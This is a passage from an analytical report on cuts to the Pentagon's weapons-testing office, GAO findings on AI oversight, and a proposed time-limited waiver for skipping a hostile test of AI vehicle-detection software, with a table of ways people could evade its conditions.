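| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
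| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts of the same GAO review give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 posts before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO's table may omit some posts in units that the reorganization abolished. Both sources put the number remaining at 30.

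The recovery has been very uneven. Cyber assessment has regained nine of its ten posts, while land warfare, which had the most to begin with, has regained five of 19.

The office also oversees far fewer programs. Its list had between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, but there are now almost four programs for each authorized post, up from three. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so removing them did not mean losing a check. DOT&E removed others because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

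POGO compared the public versions of the list from May and July 2025 and found that the number of programs whose operational tests DOT&E oversees had dropped from 251 to 152. One of those removed was the XM7 program, which covers the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family.

Middle-tier programs are the largest gap in oversight. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs. Its action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they worried that the services could choose this route to avoid tests otherwise required by law. GAO did not report that any service had done so. It asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly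 put middle-tier programs under DOT&E.

The action officers also said they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know, and Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare. The officers worried that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Troops can often work around a fault if someone has told them about it. The Patriot crews of 2003 could not do this because nobody had taught them about the known misclassifications.

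GAO described a risk but did not name any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. That is only mildly reassuring, since an office with half its posts will also find fewer faults. In early 2026 Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May.

### The office for Responsible AI

CDAO's own small staff for checking AI is also short of people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes a central office that gives guidance while the services and agencies carry it out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that this office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The department had at least 378 uses of AI at the time.

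The council where the services are supposed to discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including their generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other organizations' practices while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing.

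GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
| --- | --- |
| Has the organization set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | Nine had |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
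| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Do any requirements for this use match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |

Oversight bodies were more common than the checks they are supposed to make. A pilot manager can close the gaps in the second and third rows in an afternoon by naming someone to watch the outputs and writing down what could go wrong.

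Ten uses out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, as GAO warned. The organizations were also reporting on themselves, so the gaps may be worse than the survey shows. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI memo, so the memo did not cause these gaps.

### Whether testing is what slows programs down

Hegseth's case against the old DOT&E was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. The claim of redundancy has some merit, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organization for operational tests, and DOT&E reviews their plans and writes its own assessment. Congress wanted this second layer because those organizations belong to the services that want the weapons.

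Most of the savings cannot have come from salaries. By the press count, the order removed 96 posts, so $300 million a year would be about $3 million per post. Much of the savings presumably came from contractor support, which had supplied expertise the staff lacked and which the order ended within seven days. The sum is large for a test office but small compared with what a missed fault can cost. Demonstrating and fixing the upgraded missile interceptors cost $1.3 billion, more than four years of these savings, although DOT&E existed at the time and did not prevent that expense.

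Hegseth made the broader argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of paying for something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that troops suffer, for instance because they lack something they need. The trade makes sense if a failure costs only money, as it mostly did with IVAS, but not if nobody finds the fault before troops rely on the system, because the acquisition risk has then become an operational one. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" for roughly this reason.

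GAO's evidence also weakens the trade's assumption that testing is what takes the time, because it points mostly to other causes of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) attributes delays in some middle-tier programs to starting with technology that needed more development. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs that entered the rapid prototyping route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The Air Force Times reported that the average time to deliver a new capability has passed 12 years and will probably rise. The Pentagon's drone efforts were delayed by other problems, such as late budgets, a wildfire and a shortage of parts.

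None of this shows how many months testing added. Working that out would require separating the time spent waiting for a test, running it, and repairing what it finds, which schedules often lump together. The time spent waiting is wasted. The repair time isn't really caused by the test, since skipping the test only postpones the repair until the weapon is in the field, where repairs usually cost more.

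Testers do cause some of the delay. GAO has made 13 recommendations for modernizing weapons tests, and the department fully accepted seven. Particle News' *GAO presses Pentagon to overhaul weapons testing policies to speed delivery* lists problems including testers' limited access to data on the T-7A training jet and an Army aircraft program that did not plan to test in repeated short cycles. GAO wants testers to join programs earlier rather than be removed from them.

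Small AI tools are the reformers' best example, because a slow check can be the main delay and a manager may have good reason to ask for a waiver. A four-week entry gate takes almost a third as long as a 90-day pilot, and an authority to operate can take longer than the pilot itself. By contrast, the operational test of IVAS took parts of two months, about 1% of a 12-year program.

### A waiver that runs out

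Suppose the vehicle software has passed four of the five tests in its entry gate. Six of the 24 teams move to a new area on 1 June, where they will have more video than they can watch, and the people who run the hostile test are not free until 8 June. A flat refusal would leave those teams without help when they need it most. A plain approval would probably mean that the test never happens, because nobody will have a reason to arrange it once the software is running. The Army can instead sign this:

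| Line | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Skipped test | The hostile test |
| Signer | The general who commands the colonel, by name |
| Reason | Six teams move on 1 June; the testers are free from 8 June |
| Limit until then | Those six teams only; an analyst checks by eye any road that the software shows as empty |
| Later test | The same test with the same pass mark, 8 to 12 June |
| Tester | A group from another command, which sends its result to the general and to the office that keeps the second copy of the log |
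| If nobody files a result | No other team gets the software |
| End | 21 June, when the software goes off unless it has passed |

The waiver covers six teams for 21 days, or 126 team-days of use. The full pilot covers 24 teams for 90 days, or 2,160 team-days. The waiver therefore exposes the Army to an untested trick for about 6% of the planned use, and it lets the six teams get the software on time.

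Whoever signs the waiver should have to answer for the harm if the software fails. Neither the colonel nor the company should sign, because both want the pilot to start, the company even more than the colonel. The reason given for the waiver has to explain why the test cannot be done before the pilot starts. "Urgent need" is not enough, because it explains only why people want the tool, which is true of almost every tool.

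The last two lines differ in strength, and the Army can choose between them. Pausing expansion doesn't affect current users, so a commander can accept it even in the middle of a campaign. Switching the software off is a stronger incentive to finish the test, but it is only safe where the fallback still works, as it does for the teams, who can go back to watching by eye. In 2004 the United States had no fallback for its first missile interceptors, so a pause on buying more would have been the better default there.

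Even when testers have a separate office, the project's leader should not write their performance reviews, control their budget or decide which data they see. Testers' independence also depends on their rank. Before the cuts, DOT&E's deputy directors had roughly the standing of a two-star general. The office replaced them with lower-ranking action officers, who do the deputies' work on top of their own and may find it harder to tell a general that a favorite program has failed.

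Whoever signs a waiver also needs to see all the waivers already in force. Suppose each of the five tests has a 40% chance of catching a certain serious fault, independently of the others. All five together miss it 8% of the time. With one test waived the figure is 13%, with two it is 22%, and with three it is 36%. Each waiver increases the chance of missing the fault by more than the one before, although each request looks equally modest. In practice, different tests catch different faults, so some waivers are worse than this suggests. If only the hostile test would reveal that a patterned tarpaulin can hide a truck from the system, the other four will miss that fault.

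### How people get around these rules

People under pressure will look for ways around a waiver's conditions, often with good intentions.

| Rule | How to evade it | What makes that harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One named signer | A committee signs, or an officer who is about to leave | One name, and the successor signs again within two weeks or the waiver ends |
| A reason | Everyone copies the same sentence about urgency | The reason must say what the unit would lose by waiting until the test date |
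| An end date | Renew the waiver every month | Each renewal goes one rank higher and states the total days so far |
| A later test | Postpone it, or make it easier | The waiver fixes the date, the cases and the pass mark |
| An outside tester | Choose a friendly one, or withhold the data | Another office picks the tester, and the contract guarantees access |
| No result, no expansion | File a page that says "testing went well" | A result counts only if it gives the number of cases and errors |
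| No result, no expansion | Call the new users a "training group" or an "experiment" | The limit applies to active accounts, whatever anyone calls them |

The last evasion is the most likely because it doesn't feel like cheating. The department already calls GenAI.mil "experimentation". An account limit is harder to get around if the technician who creates accounts works for someone outside the project and has a copy of the waiver.

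Repeated renewals are another risk. A three-week waiver renewed eight times lasts about half a year, but the general may see each request as a small extension of something already approved. Section 1061 has the same weakness at the level of Congress. Requiring every renewal request to state the waiver's total length would take little effort, and the general would then consider the full six months rather than the latest three weeks.

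These rules cannot bind a leader who outranks everyone involved and is willing to overrule them openly. Hegseth cut DOT&E with a signed memo that gave his reasons, so a rule requiring a name and reasons would not have stopped him. The memo did let GAO and Congress see who had decided what and ask for the results.

The shortest useful waiver has four lines: the skipped test, the signer's name, the end date and the outsider who will run the test. The project manager and the signer can write it in an hour. They give a copy to whoever creates the user accounts, and that person adds no users until a result arrives. The test still takes as much work as it would have before, which is 15 person-days for the hostile test.
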